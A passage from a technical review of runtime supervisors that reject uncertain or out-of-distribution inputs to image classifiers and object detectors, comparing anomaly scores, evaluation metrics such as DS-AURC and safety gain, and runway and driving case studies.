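Dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_\text{in}(x)$ and writing $g(x)$ for the likelihood ratio $p_\text{out}(x)/p_\text{in}(x)$ gives

$$e(x) + (c_2 - c_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) \;<\; c_1$$

The left side is the ideal anomaly score. It is a weighted sum of the network's conditional risk, $e(x)$, and the likelihood ratio, which is the ideal score for detecting outliers. The weighting depends on the costs and the prevalence.

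For example, suppose the loss is 1 higher for accepting an outlier than for rejecting it. One input is a blurry picture of a familiar object, and the other is a strange picture that the network would rarely get wrong if the picture were an inlier.

| Input | $e(x)$ | $g(x)$ | Score at 1% prevalence | Score at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry familiar picture | 0.30 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
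| Strange picture | 0.02 | 50 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

If the penalty for rejecting an inlier is 0.2, the supervisor should reject both pictures at 1% prevalence but only the blurry one at 0.1%. No fixed weighting of the two scores gives the right decisions at both prevalences.

Costs are hard to specify in practice, so the other two models replace them with limits. The bounded TPR-FPR model minimises the error rate on accepted inliers, subject to a minimum share of inliers accepted and a maximum share of outliers accepted. (Franc and colleagues treat the inlier as the positive class, so these shares are their TPR and FPR.) The bounded precision-recall model keeps the minimum share of inliers accepted but replaces the limit on outliers with a minimum share of inliers among the accepted inputs. That share depends on the prevalence, whereas the limits of the TPR-FPR model don't. In both models, the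 optimal score again has the form

$$s(x) = e(x) + \mu\,g(x)$$

where the limits determine the weight $\mu$ and the threshold. The best classifier is the same as it would be without a supervisor, so engineers can train the network first and design the rejection rule afterwards.

A single score can be enough if it combines information about whether the input is an outlier and whether the model is likely to misclassify an inlier. Franc and colleagues' conclusion that single-score methods are not optimal applies to scores that use only one of these. If every failure has a loss of 1 and every rejection has a constant loss, the rule simplifies to Chow's, and the single score is the total probability that the input is either an outlier or a misclassified inlier.

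### An evaluation based on the rule

The bounded models also provide a way to test supervisors. The tester chooses the two limits, using the ROC curve to check that they are achievable, then looks for the setting of each supervisor that meets both limits with the lowest error rate on accepted inliers. The result for each supervisor is this error rate, called the risk, or "unable" if no setting meets both limits. Accepted outliers don't count towards the risk because one of the limits already controls them.

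Franc and colleagues illustrate the method with one-dimensional inputs from three overlapping classes. The outliers form a narrow cluster in the middle of one class, where the classifier is confident. The supervisor must accept at least 70% of inliers and at most 20% of outliers.

| Score | AUROC for outliers | Error on accepted inliers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio only ($g$) | 0.88 | 15.7% |
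| Fixed combination ($e + 0.2g$) | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| Conditional risk only ($e$) | 0.76 | unable |
| Combination with adjustable weight | 0.88 | 13.3% |

The best possible outlier detector has the highest error rate of the three scores that meet the limits. The conditional risk, the best possible score for finding mistakes, can't meet the limits because it is low where the outliers are.

Gains on real images were much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, CIFAR-100 as the outliers and 80% of inliers accepted, the error rate was 0.676% for softmax, 0.665% for the distance to the nearest training examples and 0.652% for the two combined. On roughly 8,000 accepted inliers, the combination avoids about one more mistake than the distance alone. Franc and colleagues say that their combinations outperform the other methods in all metrics, but some of the results are ties. Searching over $\mu$ also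 guarantees that the combination does at least as well as either score on the data used for the search, because setting $\mu$ to zero leaves only softmax and making it very large leaves only the distance.

### The missing likelihood ratio

Nobody knows the true $g(x)$, because it depends on outliers that the supervisor has not yet encountered. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved that no method can learn the optimal rule from inliers alone if it has to work for every possible distribution of inliers and outliers. For example, two roads could have the same ordinary traffic but different unusual objects, so that each needs a different rule. A supervisor trained only on the ordinary traffic would use the same rule on both.

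Every score computed from inliers alone therefore relies on an assumption about what outliers look like. The residual score, for instance, relies on outliers having features that point in directions where the training data hardly vary. *CORE* (2026) rescales an energy score and a residual-based score using their means and standard deviations on training data, then adds them. Rescaling puts the two scores on a common scale, but weighting them equally is another assumption about the outliers.

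The alternative is to collect some outliers. The 2024 paper's method, POSCOD, estimates $g(x)$ by training a second classifier to distinguish known inliers from an unlabelled mixture of inliers and outliers. An engineer could collect this mixture by recording the inputs the network receives in use.

### SIRC: adjusting the softmax score

SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), by Xia and Bouganis, uses only inlier data. It starts from a softmax score and increases it when a second score, such as the residual or the feature norm, is unusual. With the maximum softmax probability as the main score, the anomaly score is

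$$\left(1 - \max_k p_k\right)\left(1 + e^{-b\,(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

Here $S_2$ is the second score, with its sign chosen so that outliers tend to score lower. The constant $a$ is three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$ on inliers, and $b$ is one divided by the standard deviation.

For an input with an average $S_2$, the second factor is 1.05, so the softmax score hardly changes. The factor rises to 2 when $S_2$ is three standard deviations below the mean and 8.4 when it is five below. An input with 99% confidence and an $S_2$ five standard deviations below the mean therefore gets the same anomaly score as an input with 92% confidence and an average $S_2$.

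Because the factor is close to 1 for almost all inliers, SIRC mostly keeps softmax's ranking of mistakes. On the ResNet-50, using the residual as the second score raised $P(O > C)$ from 91.0% to 92.6% and lowered $P(W > C)$ by less than 0.2 points. SIRC is also robust to a bad second score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual had an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than chance, but combining it with softmax entropy only lowered the AUROC from 0.969 to 0.967. ViM, which instead adds the residual to energy, accepted 45% of those frames when it accepted 95% of the correct inliers, compared with 14% for energy alone.

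Multiplication also has a drawback when the softmax probability rounds to exactly 1, because the first factor is then zero and the anomaly score stays at zero however strange the input is. The optimal rule adds the two parts, so a large enough $g(x)$ leads to a rejection even when the conditional risk is zero. Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues both note that SIRC's formula is not optimal in general, though it performed well in their experiments.

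### Plug-in estimators

Narasimhan and colleagues derived a rule of the same additive form, starting from a limit on the share of all inputs that the supervisor may reject. They then replaced its unknown quantities with estimates, which is what "plug-in" means. The "black-box" version uses existing scores and only inlier data:

$$\left(1 - \max_k p_k\right) + \frac{\mu}{s(x)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is an existing outlier score that takes the place of $p_\text{in}(x)/p_\text{out}(x)$, and $\mu$ depends on the costs and the rejection limit.

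The loss-based version learns the ratio from an unlabelled mixture, in four steps:

- Train the network to classify the inliers and, at the same time, to distinguish inliers from the mixture. The second task gives an estimate of $p_\text{mix}(x)/p_\text{in}(x)$.
- Average this estimate over inputs that are certainly inliers. Since $p_\text{out}$ is zero for them, the average is the share of inliers in the mixture.
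- Subtract that share from the estimated ratio and divide by the share of outliers, which leaves $p_\text{out}(x)/p_\text{in}(x)$.
- Put this ratio and the softmax probabilities into the optimal rule.

Narasimhan and colleagues used randomly chosen inliers for the second step. This overestimates the inlier share if some outliers look like inliers.

The experiments used equal numbers of inliers and outliers and weighted an accepted outlier three times as heavily as an accepted mistake on an inlier. The table gives the area under the resulting risk-coverage curve for four of the test cases, where lower values are better.

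| Inliers | Outliers | Softmax | SIRC with residual | Black-box with residual | Black-box with feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.204 | 0.223 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.350 | 0.355 | 0.461 | 0.241 |
| ImageNet | Faces | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The black-box estimator can be much better than SIRC, but it is much less predictable. With the feature norm, it beat softmax on all five outlier sets in the main CIFAR-100 comparison but lost to softmax on all eight in the ImageNet comparison. The additive rule is optimal only if $s(x)$ approximates the likelihood ratio, and a feature norm is not a ratio of probabilities. SIRC's more conservative formula limits the damage when the second score is poor.

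The loss-based version's performance depends on the outliers in its mixture. It had the lowest area on five of seven outlier sets when those outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers. When they came from a different dataset, the black-box versions, which used no outliers, often did better.

### ShiftGuard: when a second score hurts

A second score is worth adding only if it helps more on outliers than it hurts on inliers. Gogulapati's ShiftGuard experiment measured only the harm on inliers, because its tests contained no outliers. Adding a feature distance lowered the failure AUROC, which the experiment's design partly explains.

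The distance is the root-mean-square difference between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class, after scaling every feature to the same mean and spread. Gogulapati calculated the averages from the correctly classified images in a reference set of 1,000. A logistic regression fitted on another 1,000 images combined the distance with the maximum softmax probability and the entropy to predict whether the network was wrong.

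Most of the harm occurred among the images that the supervisor rated most reliable. The table shows how many mistakes the supervisor accepted on the 10,000 test images.

| Coverage | Softmax and entropy | Softmax, entropy and distance | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 34 | 48 |
| 70% | 43 | 111 | 157 |
| 80% | 99 | 171 | 269 |
| 90% | 282 | 286 | 461 |

Gogulapati suggests, but did not test, that the distance disrupts the ranking of the confident images. This is plausible. The top softmax probability had a standard deviation of 0.074 on the fitting images. A drop from 99.9% to 99% could mean ten times as many mistakes, but it is only an eighth of a standard deviation. Ordinary differences in distance are several times larger on the same scale. SIRC avoids this problem because its second factor barely varies among ordinary images.

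The weaker ranking also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. With 1,000 labelled images for choosing the threshold and a 5% limit on the error rate, the three-signal score accepted 80.6% of test images, compared with 84.8% for softmax and entropy. With 250 labelled images, softmax and entropy still accepted 70.8%, but no threshold on the three-signal score met the requirements for the guarantee.

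None of this shows that distances are useless, because a test without outliers gives them no chance to help.

### Two thresholds: DS-F1 and DS-AURC

A supervisor can set a separate threshold for each of two scores, rather than merging them, and accept an input only if it passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues proposed two "double scoring" (DS) measures for such supervisors.

DS-F1 is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which are defined differently here than in outlier detection. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are correctly classified inliers. Recall is the share of all inliers that the supervisor accepts and the network classifies correctly, so it can't exceed the network's accuracy on inliers.

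DS-AURC extends AURC. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, which in this paper is the share of inliers accepted, not of all inputs. The calculation has three steps:

- Try a grid of threshold pairs and record the coverage and risk of each, counting accepted outliers as failures.
- Divide the coverage axis into narrow intervals and keep only the lowest risk in each.
- Calculate the area under the curve through these lowest risks.

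The main tests used softmax to score likely mistakes and paired it with various outlier scores. The table gives average risks for a CIFAR-100 network.

| Outlier score | Near outliers, alone | Near outliers, with softmax | Far outliers, alone | Far outliers, with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 20.26% | 20.24% | 36.81% | 36.76% |
| Nearest neighbours | 22.08% | 19.73% | 34.71% | 33.47% |
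| ViM | 27.05% | 19.84% | 35.94% | 32.11% |
| Gram | 53.61% | 20.11% | 54.86% | 31.31% |

Gram, which checks the correlations between a network's activations, has the highest risk of the four when used alone, but the lowest on far outliers when paired with softmax. Anyone comparing only single scores would probably have ruled it out. No pairing helps much on near outliers. Likewise, the best pairing raises DS-F1 from 67.4 to 67.7 on near outliers and from 57.0 to 59.2 on far ones.

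### Why DS-AURC can't be worse

Li, Sha and colleagues prove that DS-AURC is never higher than the ordinary AURC and present this as an advantage of double scoring. The proof is correct, but the result comes from searching for the best pair of thresholds and holds even if the added score is useless. Setting one threshold to accept every input leaves only the other score in use, so the possible pairs include every supervisor that uses a single score. The best pair therefore can't do worse than the best threshold on either score alone.

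The twenty-input example shows how a meaningless score can lower the AURC. Supervisor B has an AURC of 0.334, mainly because of the wrong inlier at rank 2. Suppose a tester gives each input a random number as a second score. This wrong inlier has a one-in-twenty chance of getting the highest number. If it does, a second threshold that rejects only this input cuts the area to 0.244 (with coverage measured over all inputs). If the random numbers don't help, the search uses B's original curve, so the area does not increase.

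Luck of this kind matters less with thousands of images, and it can't explain Gram's improvement on far outliers. A more serious problem is that the search uses the test outliers themselves. Reaching the lowest risk at each coverage requires thresholds suited to those outliers, which an engineer won't have seen before deployment. The paper calls the result an "optimistic bound".

The guarantee also covers only the two scores in the pair. Softmax paired with OpenMax has a DS-AURC of 20.18% on near outliers, but SIRC with the residual reaches 19.89% with a single threshold. Pairing softmax with itself lowers the figure from 20.26% to 20.24%, purely from taking the minimum in each interval.

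One set of published values contradicts the proof. With softmax as the outlier score and ViM as the score for mistakes, the paper reports a DS-AURC of 67.3%, although softmax alone has an AURC of 20.26%. ViM paired with itself has a DS-AURC of 68.0%, although its AURC alone is 27.05%. Li, Sha and colleagues attribute the high values to ViM's poor ranking of inliers, but the minimum covers threshold choices that ignore the second score, so a poor second score can't raise it. A reversed sign or a grid that leaves out the loosest thresholds seems a more likely cause.

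### A fair comparison

Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a small test that provides better evidence because they fixed the thresholds in advance. They chose the thresholds using CIFAR-100 validation images, with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, then tested them on other CIFAR-100 images, with handwritten digits as outliers.

| Scores | F1 with validation thresholds | F1 with thresholds chosen on the test set |
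|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair still does best, but its lead over ReAct shrinks from 1.6 points to 1.1, and fixing the thresholds in advance worsens its result by 5.9 points. The minimum softmax confidence chosen on the validation data was 92.7%, whereas the best minimum for the test, in combination with ReAct, was 37.1%. Choosing suitable thresholds mattered far more here than adding a second score. The test covers only one pair of scores and one change of outliers, so it can't show how often the pair would do best.

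A convincing comparison would need separate images for fitting the combination, choosing the thresholds and measuring the result. Gogulapati's experiment is a good model for the inliers because it used different images for training the network, selecting the version to test, calculating the class averages, fitting the regression, choosing thresholds and final testing. The outliers need the same separation, with several test sets from sources not used in tuning. Otherwise, the test measures only how well the supervisor handles outliers it was tuned for.

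Single scores should get the same tuning as pairs, and the baseline should be the strongest single score, which may be a combined score such as SIRC. The statistics must also account for the larger search over pairs. Gogulapati tried 21 thresholds per score and corrected the error bounds for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of labelled images. Two scores with 21 thresholds each already give 441 threshold pairs, so a similar guarantee would need a stricter correction and usually more labelled images.

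Shuffling the second score randomly among the images and repeating the whole procedure would show how much of any gain comes from the search alone. Gogulapati resamples the test images, keeping each image's scores together, to get an interval for the difference between two supervisors. For the three-signal score against softmax and entropy, the interval for the difference in failure AUROC was −0.049 to −0.035. This interval reflects only the random choice of test images, so a comparison would also need several separately trained networks.

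## Counting safety gained and service lost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed directly measuring how much harm a supervisor prevents and how much service it interrupts. A difference in failure AUROC doesn't measure either effect at the threshold where the supervisor will run. Safety gain (SG) is the hazard the supervisor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the useful work the system loses. When testers count single images, these measures give one point on a risk-coverage curve. The general definitions also apply to whole drives and flights.

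### From returns to counts

The general form treats a drive or flight as a series of steps. At each step the system earns a safety reward, which is low during a collision, and a mission reward for making progress. Adding up the rewards from one image to the end of the run gives a safety return $S$ and a mission return $M$. Let $f$ be the network alone, $(f,m)$ the network with its supervisor, and $f^*$ a network that is always right. Averaged over the inputs the system may meet,

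$$\text{SG} = \mathbb{E}[S_{f,m} - S_f], \qquad \text{RH} = \mathbb{E}[S_{f^*} - S_{f,m}], \qquad \text{AC} = \mathbb{E}[M_f - M_{f,m}]$$

Nobody can calculate these returns for every possible future, so testers use approximations. The simplest is to score each image separately. The safety return is 0 if the supervisor accepts a failure and 1 otherwise, and the mission return is 0 if it rejects a correct output and 1 otherwise. SG is then the share of all images where the supervisor rejects a failure, RH the share where it accepts a failure, and AC the share where it rejects a correct output.

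RH is therefore the generalised risk. The supervisor rejects a share SG + AC of the images, which gives the other two quantities:

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \text{SG} - \text{AC}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{RH}}{1 - \text{SG} - \text{AC}}$$

In the twenty-input example, with the inputs at ranks 1 to 13 accepted, the values are:

| | SG | RH | AC | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
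| Supervisor A | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 65% | 7.7% |
| Supervisor B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 65% | 30.8% |

For both, SG and RH add up to 0.40, the network's failure rate without a supervisor. This sum can't depend on the supervisor, so it is a useful check on published tables. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compares five supervisors of one object detector on the same driving images, but the sums in its main comparison range from 0.40 to 0.47. At least some of those values must be wrong or come from different images.

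Another check is to compare the supervisor with random rejection, which on average leaves the selective risk unchanged. A supervisor lowers the risk only if failures are more common among its rejections than among all inputs:

$$\frac{\text{SG}}{\text{SG} + \text{AC}} > \text{SG} + \text{RH}$$

Guerin and colleagues tested two supervisors on CIFAR-10 images, some with altered brightness. One used the classifier's own features and had an SG of 0.074 and an AC of 0.154, so 32.5% of its rejections were network failures. The network failed on the same share of all the images, so this supervisor did no better than chance. The other used features from an autoencoder, and 38% of its rejections were network failures.

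### Finding the runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, from April 2026, reports the three measures for YOLOv5-n, a small object detector trained to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The training set has 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the main test set has 2,212 ordinary ("nominal") images of 79 other runways. An image counts as a failure if the detector misses the runway or draws any box that doesn't match it closely.

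The study tests three supervisors and proposes using them together. The operating-conditions supervisor checks that the aircraft's position and angles are within the range planned for a landing approach. The outlier detector rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is unusual. The internal-feature supervisor works like Outside-the-Box. The last three columns of the table follow from the published SG, RH and AC.

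| Supervisor | SG | RH | AC | Coverage | Selective risk | Failures among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% | |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 79.5% | 19.6% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80.9% | 19.9% | 21% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 18.1% | 38% |
| Conditions and features | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72.3% | 17.6% | 27% |
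| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59.2% | 17.7% | 24% |

The outlier detector barely beats random rejection, which would leave the risk at 20.2%. The internal-feature supervisor achieves more, with fewer than half as many needless rejections as the outlier detector. Comparing the three single supervisors by SG alone would miss this difference and make them look equally useful.

The three supervisors together reject about half of the failures, which the study presents as evidence that they complement one another. But they also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch 41% of the failures. Adding image statistics to the other two supervisors rejects another 13% of images without lowering the risk. RH falls from 0.127 to 0.105 only because the system uses the network less.

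The study then applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths each, making 15 altered copies of the test set. The table converts seven of the results.

| Corruption | Risk without a supervisor | Image statistics: coverage | Image statistics: risk | Internal features: coverage | Internal features: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28.1% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 84.9% | 25.3% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 85.7% | 23.8% |
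| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 80.6% | 40.6% | 83.0% | 39.3% |
| Defocus blur, strong | 61.6% | 0% | undefined | 71.6% | 67.9% |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 0.2% | 0% | 84.7% | 33.1% |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 60.0% | 0% | undefined | 81.7% | 68.9% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6% | 0% | undefined | 86.8% | 88.6% |

Under mild noise, the outlier detector leaves no residual hazard (RH), but its AC is high. It rejects the 31.9% of images on which the network fails and needlessly rejects another 67.9%, so it accepts only about 0.2%. Rejecting every image would give the same RH, and the detector does so on five of the 15 corrupted sets.

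The internal-feature supervisor raised the selective risk at all three noise levels and under strong defocus blur, and raised it slightly under medium frosted blur. Under strong noise, it rejected 46% of the images that the network got right but only 6% of those the network got wrong. One possible reason is that this supervisor examines the features behind each box the detector draws, so it may have nothing to examine if the noise hides the runway completely and the detector draws no box.

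The study accepts the outlier detector's high rejection rates because such corruptions are rare in practice. That is reasonable if the aircraft has another way to land. The study also concludes that none of these supervisors yet keeps a safety-critical system available enough, and the converted figures support this.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Deciding whether a lower RH is worth a higher AC requires some idea of what each kind of error costs. Suppose an accepted failure costs $c$ and each use of the fallback costs $d$, whether or not the network was wrong. The average loss per input is

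$$c\,\text{RH} + d\,(\text{SG} + \text{AC})$$

Lowering the threshold reduces the loss if the share of failures among the additional rejections is more than $d/c$. This is Chow's rule applied to groups of inputs. On a plot of generalised risk against coverage, points with equal loss lie on a straight line with slope $d/c$, and the best threshold is at the point where the lowest such line that meets the curve touches it.

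The table gives the best thresholds for A and B, with the cost of one fallback as the unit.

| Cost of an accepted failure | Loss without a supervisor | A: inputs rejected | A: loss | B: inputs rejected | B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 7 | 0.475 | 4 | 0.825 |
| 3.5 | 1.40 | 7 | 0.525 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.55 | 19 | 0.95 |

A's best threshold becomes stricter when a failure is more than four times as bad as a fallback, because catching the outlier at rank 10 also means rejecting three correct inliers. B's best threshold jumps from 4 rejections to 19 once a failure is more than three times as bad as a fallback, because B ranks the failures so badly that it is better to hardly use the network.

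Using the network on accepted inputs gives a lower expected loss than always using the fallback only if the selective risk is below $d/c$. The lowest selective risk in the nominal runway test is 17.6%, so if an accepted failure is more than 5.7 times as bad as a fallback, always using the fallback is better than any tested option that uses the network. A badly placed runway box could easily be that much worse than handing control back to the pilots, although the study's strict definition of failure also includes boxes that are only slightly off.

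In Guerin and colleagues' general form, each error can also have its own safety return, so that reading a stop sign as a 30 speed limit counts as worse than reading a 30 limit as 20. An engineer who is unsure of these values should check whether the chosen threshold changes as they vary over a plausible range.

### Weiss and Tonella's combined score

Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, approached the same trade-off from software engineering. They argued that testers should evaluate the network and its supervisor together, since the system ignores the network's output whenever the supervisor rejects an input. Their "supervised accuracy" is the accuracy on accepted inputs, or one minus the selective risk, and their acceptance rate is the coverage. For supervised accuracy $a_s$ and acceptance rate $\Delta$, the combined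 score is

$$S_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,a_s\,\Delta}{\beta^2 a_s + \Delta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the harmonic mean of the two, and a smaller $\beta$ gives accuracy more weight. For tasks other than classification, a performance measure rescaled to between 0 and 1 can replace accuracy.

They tested softmax scores, dropout and ensembles of separately trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet, with and without corruption. They set thresholds by how many false alarms would be acceptable on ordinary validation images. No method had the best $S_1$ in every test. Ensembles ranked well overall, and plain softmax scores often beat dropout, which takes more computation.

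Weiss and Tonella concluded that any supervisor is better than none, because every one they tested at least maintained the network's accuracy and most raised it. The runway results show that this isn't true in general. Even their own score doesn't always support the conclusion, as with the corrupted digits. The bottom two rows of the table use the maximum softmax probability with a loose and a strict threshold. The no-supervisor scores and the last column follow from the formula.

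| Setting | Supervised accuracy | Acceptance rate | $S_1$ | $S_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 74% | 100% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Loose threshold | 84% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Strict threshold | 96% | 48% | 0.64 | 0.80 |

A network that is wrong on 26% of inputs gets its highest $S_1$ without a supervisor. As a harmonic mean, $S_1$ weights accuracy and coverage equally, which may suit a photo-sorting website but hardly suits a car. Halving $\beta$ changes the ranking, and no single cost ratio corresponds to a given $\beta$. Accuracy and coverage are more useful reported separately than combined in the score.

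### From single images to whole runs

A supervisor in a moving vehicle can score well on single images but poorly over a whole run. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car on a city street where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The car braked if an object detector found a pedestrian in its path. The supervisor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if the detected boxes changed implausibly between images. They ran the scenario 53 times, with smoke, sun flare, rain and other disturbances.

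| What they counted | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors on single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time over whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The supervisor cut selective risk on single images from 24.7% to 8.0% at 75% coverage. Over whole runs, however, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%.

Much of the difference in availability arises because the supervisor checks many images per drive, and in this simulation the first rejection ended the drive. An AC of 0.065 means that the supervisor rejected about 9% of the images that the detector got right. If those false alarms were independent, the car would have only about a 1% chance of getting through 50 such images without one. Real false alarms come in clusters, but a small error rate per image can still stop most journeys.

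Individual mistakes can also be harmless when a system checks many images in a row. In the driving system that Salvi and colleagues analysed, the tracker drops a car ahead only after nine consecutive missed detections, and a crash follows after five more. If the detector had a 20% chance of missing the car on each image, 14 independent misses in a row would be almost impossible. But fog or glare can make it miss the same car in many consecutive images, so testers need to know how often errors occur in a row as well as how many there are.

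Salvi and colleagues also repeated their comparison counting only missed cars in the vehicle's path, which reduced the total hazard from at least 40% of images to about 0.5%. Their own supervisor had by far the lowest AC, 0.032, which they present as a strength, but its SG was zero because it caught none of the dangerous misses.

After rejecting an image, a supervisor can trigger another camera reading instead of aborting immediately. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The supervisor accepts 82.1% of images, and the system aborts only after a set number of consecutive rejections. With a limit of three, the probability of three rejections in a row is $0.179^3$, or about 0.6%, if each image is an independent draw. The model assumes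 this independence, but a dirty lens would violate it.

### Alarms per minute and warning time

Evaluators can also count events instead of images. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* for supervisors of driving planners, which are networks that turn camera images into a path for the car. Their RiskMonitor predicts whether the planned path will hit another road user within three seconds. Because these three-second windows overlap, one dangerous situation produces several positive images in a row, which they counted as one episode. They also counted each false alarm once, however many images it lasted.

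On recorded drives, the better version of RiskMonitor had an AUROC of about 90% for each of four planners. It detected between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, and between 71% and 84% at one every 30 seconds. Drivers would not tolerate false alarms that often, and the 50 minutes of test driving were too short to measure detection at a more tolerable rate, such as one false alarm an hour.

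A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) argues that a supervisor has to predict a safety violation early enough for the system or a person to respond, and that most existing methods look for wrong predictions instead. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs 2.3 seconds and 16 metres to stop. An alarm one second before impact would count as a success if each image were scored separately, but the car would still hit the obstacle.

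### When the fallback is dangerous

The simple forms of SG and RH assume that every rejection leads to safety. If the fallback itself fails on a share $q$ of the rejected inputs, the total hazard is

$$\text{RH} + q\,(\text{SG} + \text{AC})$$

The supervisor then reduces the hazard only if $q$ is smaller than the share of failures among its rejections. For the outlier detector on the nominal runway images, that share is 21%. Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing control to a human driver can be dangerous when the driver must react quickly, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

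In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a network proposes emergency landing zones for a drone, and the supervisor examines each one at higher resolution. If it rejects them all, the drone switches off its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The supervisor removed 80% of the hazard when judged on individual zones, but about a third when judged by where the drone would actually land, because rejecting a good zone could leave only worse options. The general form of SG can even be negative in such a case, whereas a risk-coverage curve cannot show that a needless rejection caused harm.

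The vehicle also has to act on the alarm. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road. A rule-based supervisor requested braking, but the driving software kept its original plan because that plan had a higher score, and the car hit the animals. An uncertainty-based supervisor never raised an alarm. A test that recorded only collisions could not distinguish these two faults.

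### The same scenario with and without a supervisor

Simulators can replay the same situation with the supervisor on and off, so testers can see which accidents it prevents. Xiong and colleagues attached three supervisors in turn to UniAD, a planner, in a simulator called NeuroNCAP. RiskMonitor-T reads the planner's internal representations, RiskMonitor-G also uses the predicted paths of other road users, and the third supervisor is a simple rule that checks whether those paths overlap the car's own. A supervisor's first alarm made the car brake to a standstill. They ran each configuration 50 times on each of 20 combinations of scene and scenario, with the same random seeds.

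| | No supervisor | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on single images | | 77.6% | 87.2% | 79.8% |
| Collisions, stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 6.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Collisions, frontal approach | 85.2% | 43.6% | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| Collisions, approach from the side | 70.0% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Collisions, average | 63.9% | 26.5% | 23.7% | 33.3% |

The simple rule has a slightly higher AUROC than RiskMonitor-T, a difference well within the margin of error, but more collisions remain when the simple rule is used. Nearly all of the difference in collisions comes from the frontal scenarios, where another vehicle approaches fast. Late alarms may be the reason, but the published collision rates don't separate late alarms from missing ones.

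The test measures safety gained but not service lost. Every scenario is dangerous, so the test would not penalize a supervisor that braked at the first image of every run. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the system is ready for real roads. A full test would also include long stretches of ordinary driving and count needless stops per hour as well as collisions.

Ferreira and colleagues describe a taxiing simulation in which a combination of four supervisors kept the aircraft on the runway every time the network would have steered it off. They caution that simulators differ from the real world, where new threats can appear. Recordings of real drives avoid that problem, but they can't show what would have happened if the car had braked.

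## How results change with the network, the outlier set and the threshold

A supervisor can do well with one network and outlier set and badly with another. Henriksson's group examined this in two follow-ups to the 2019 framework. Both tracked how supervisors performed as the networks trained, and the second also added more networks and more kinds of outlier.

### Testing every tenth epoch

In the first follow-up, from 2019, Henriksson and colleagues trained VGG16 and DenseNet on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). They trained each network three times, once on the plain images, once on randomly altered copies, and once on altered copies with a learning rate that changed during training. Every ten epochs, they tested a softmax supervisor and an OpenMax supervisor, with Tiny ImageNet images as outliers.

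AUROC rose almost linearly with the network's accuracy, but the number of missed outliers also went up in the most accurate epochs. With the apparently swapped FNR95 and P95 columns put right, the softmax results for the best epoch of each run are:

| Network and training | Accuracy | AUROC | Outliers missed, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, plain | 86.1% | 0.805 | 45 |
| VGG16, altered images | 91.2% | 0.845 | 15 |
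| VGG16, altered images and changing rate | 92.0% | 0.814 | 105 |
| DenseNet, plain | 89.8% | 0.824 | 15 |
| DenseNet, altered images | 93.1% | 0.848 | 24 |
| DenseNet, altered images and changing rate | 94.6% | 0.875 | 49 |

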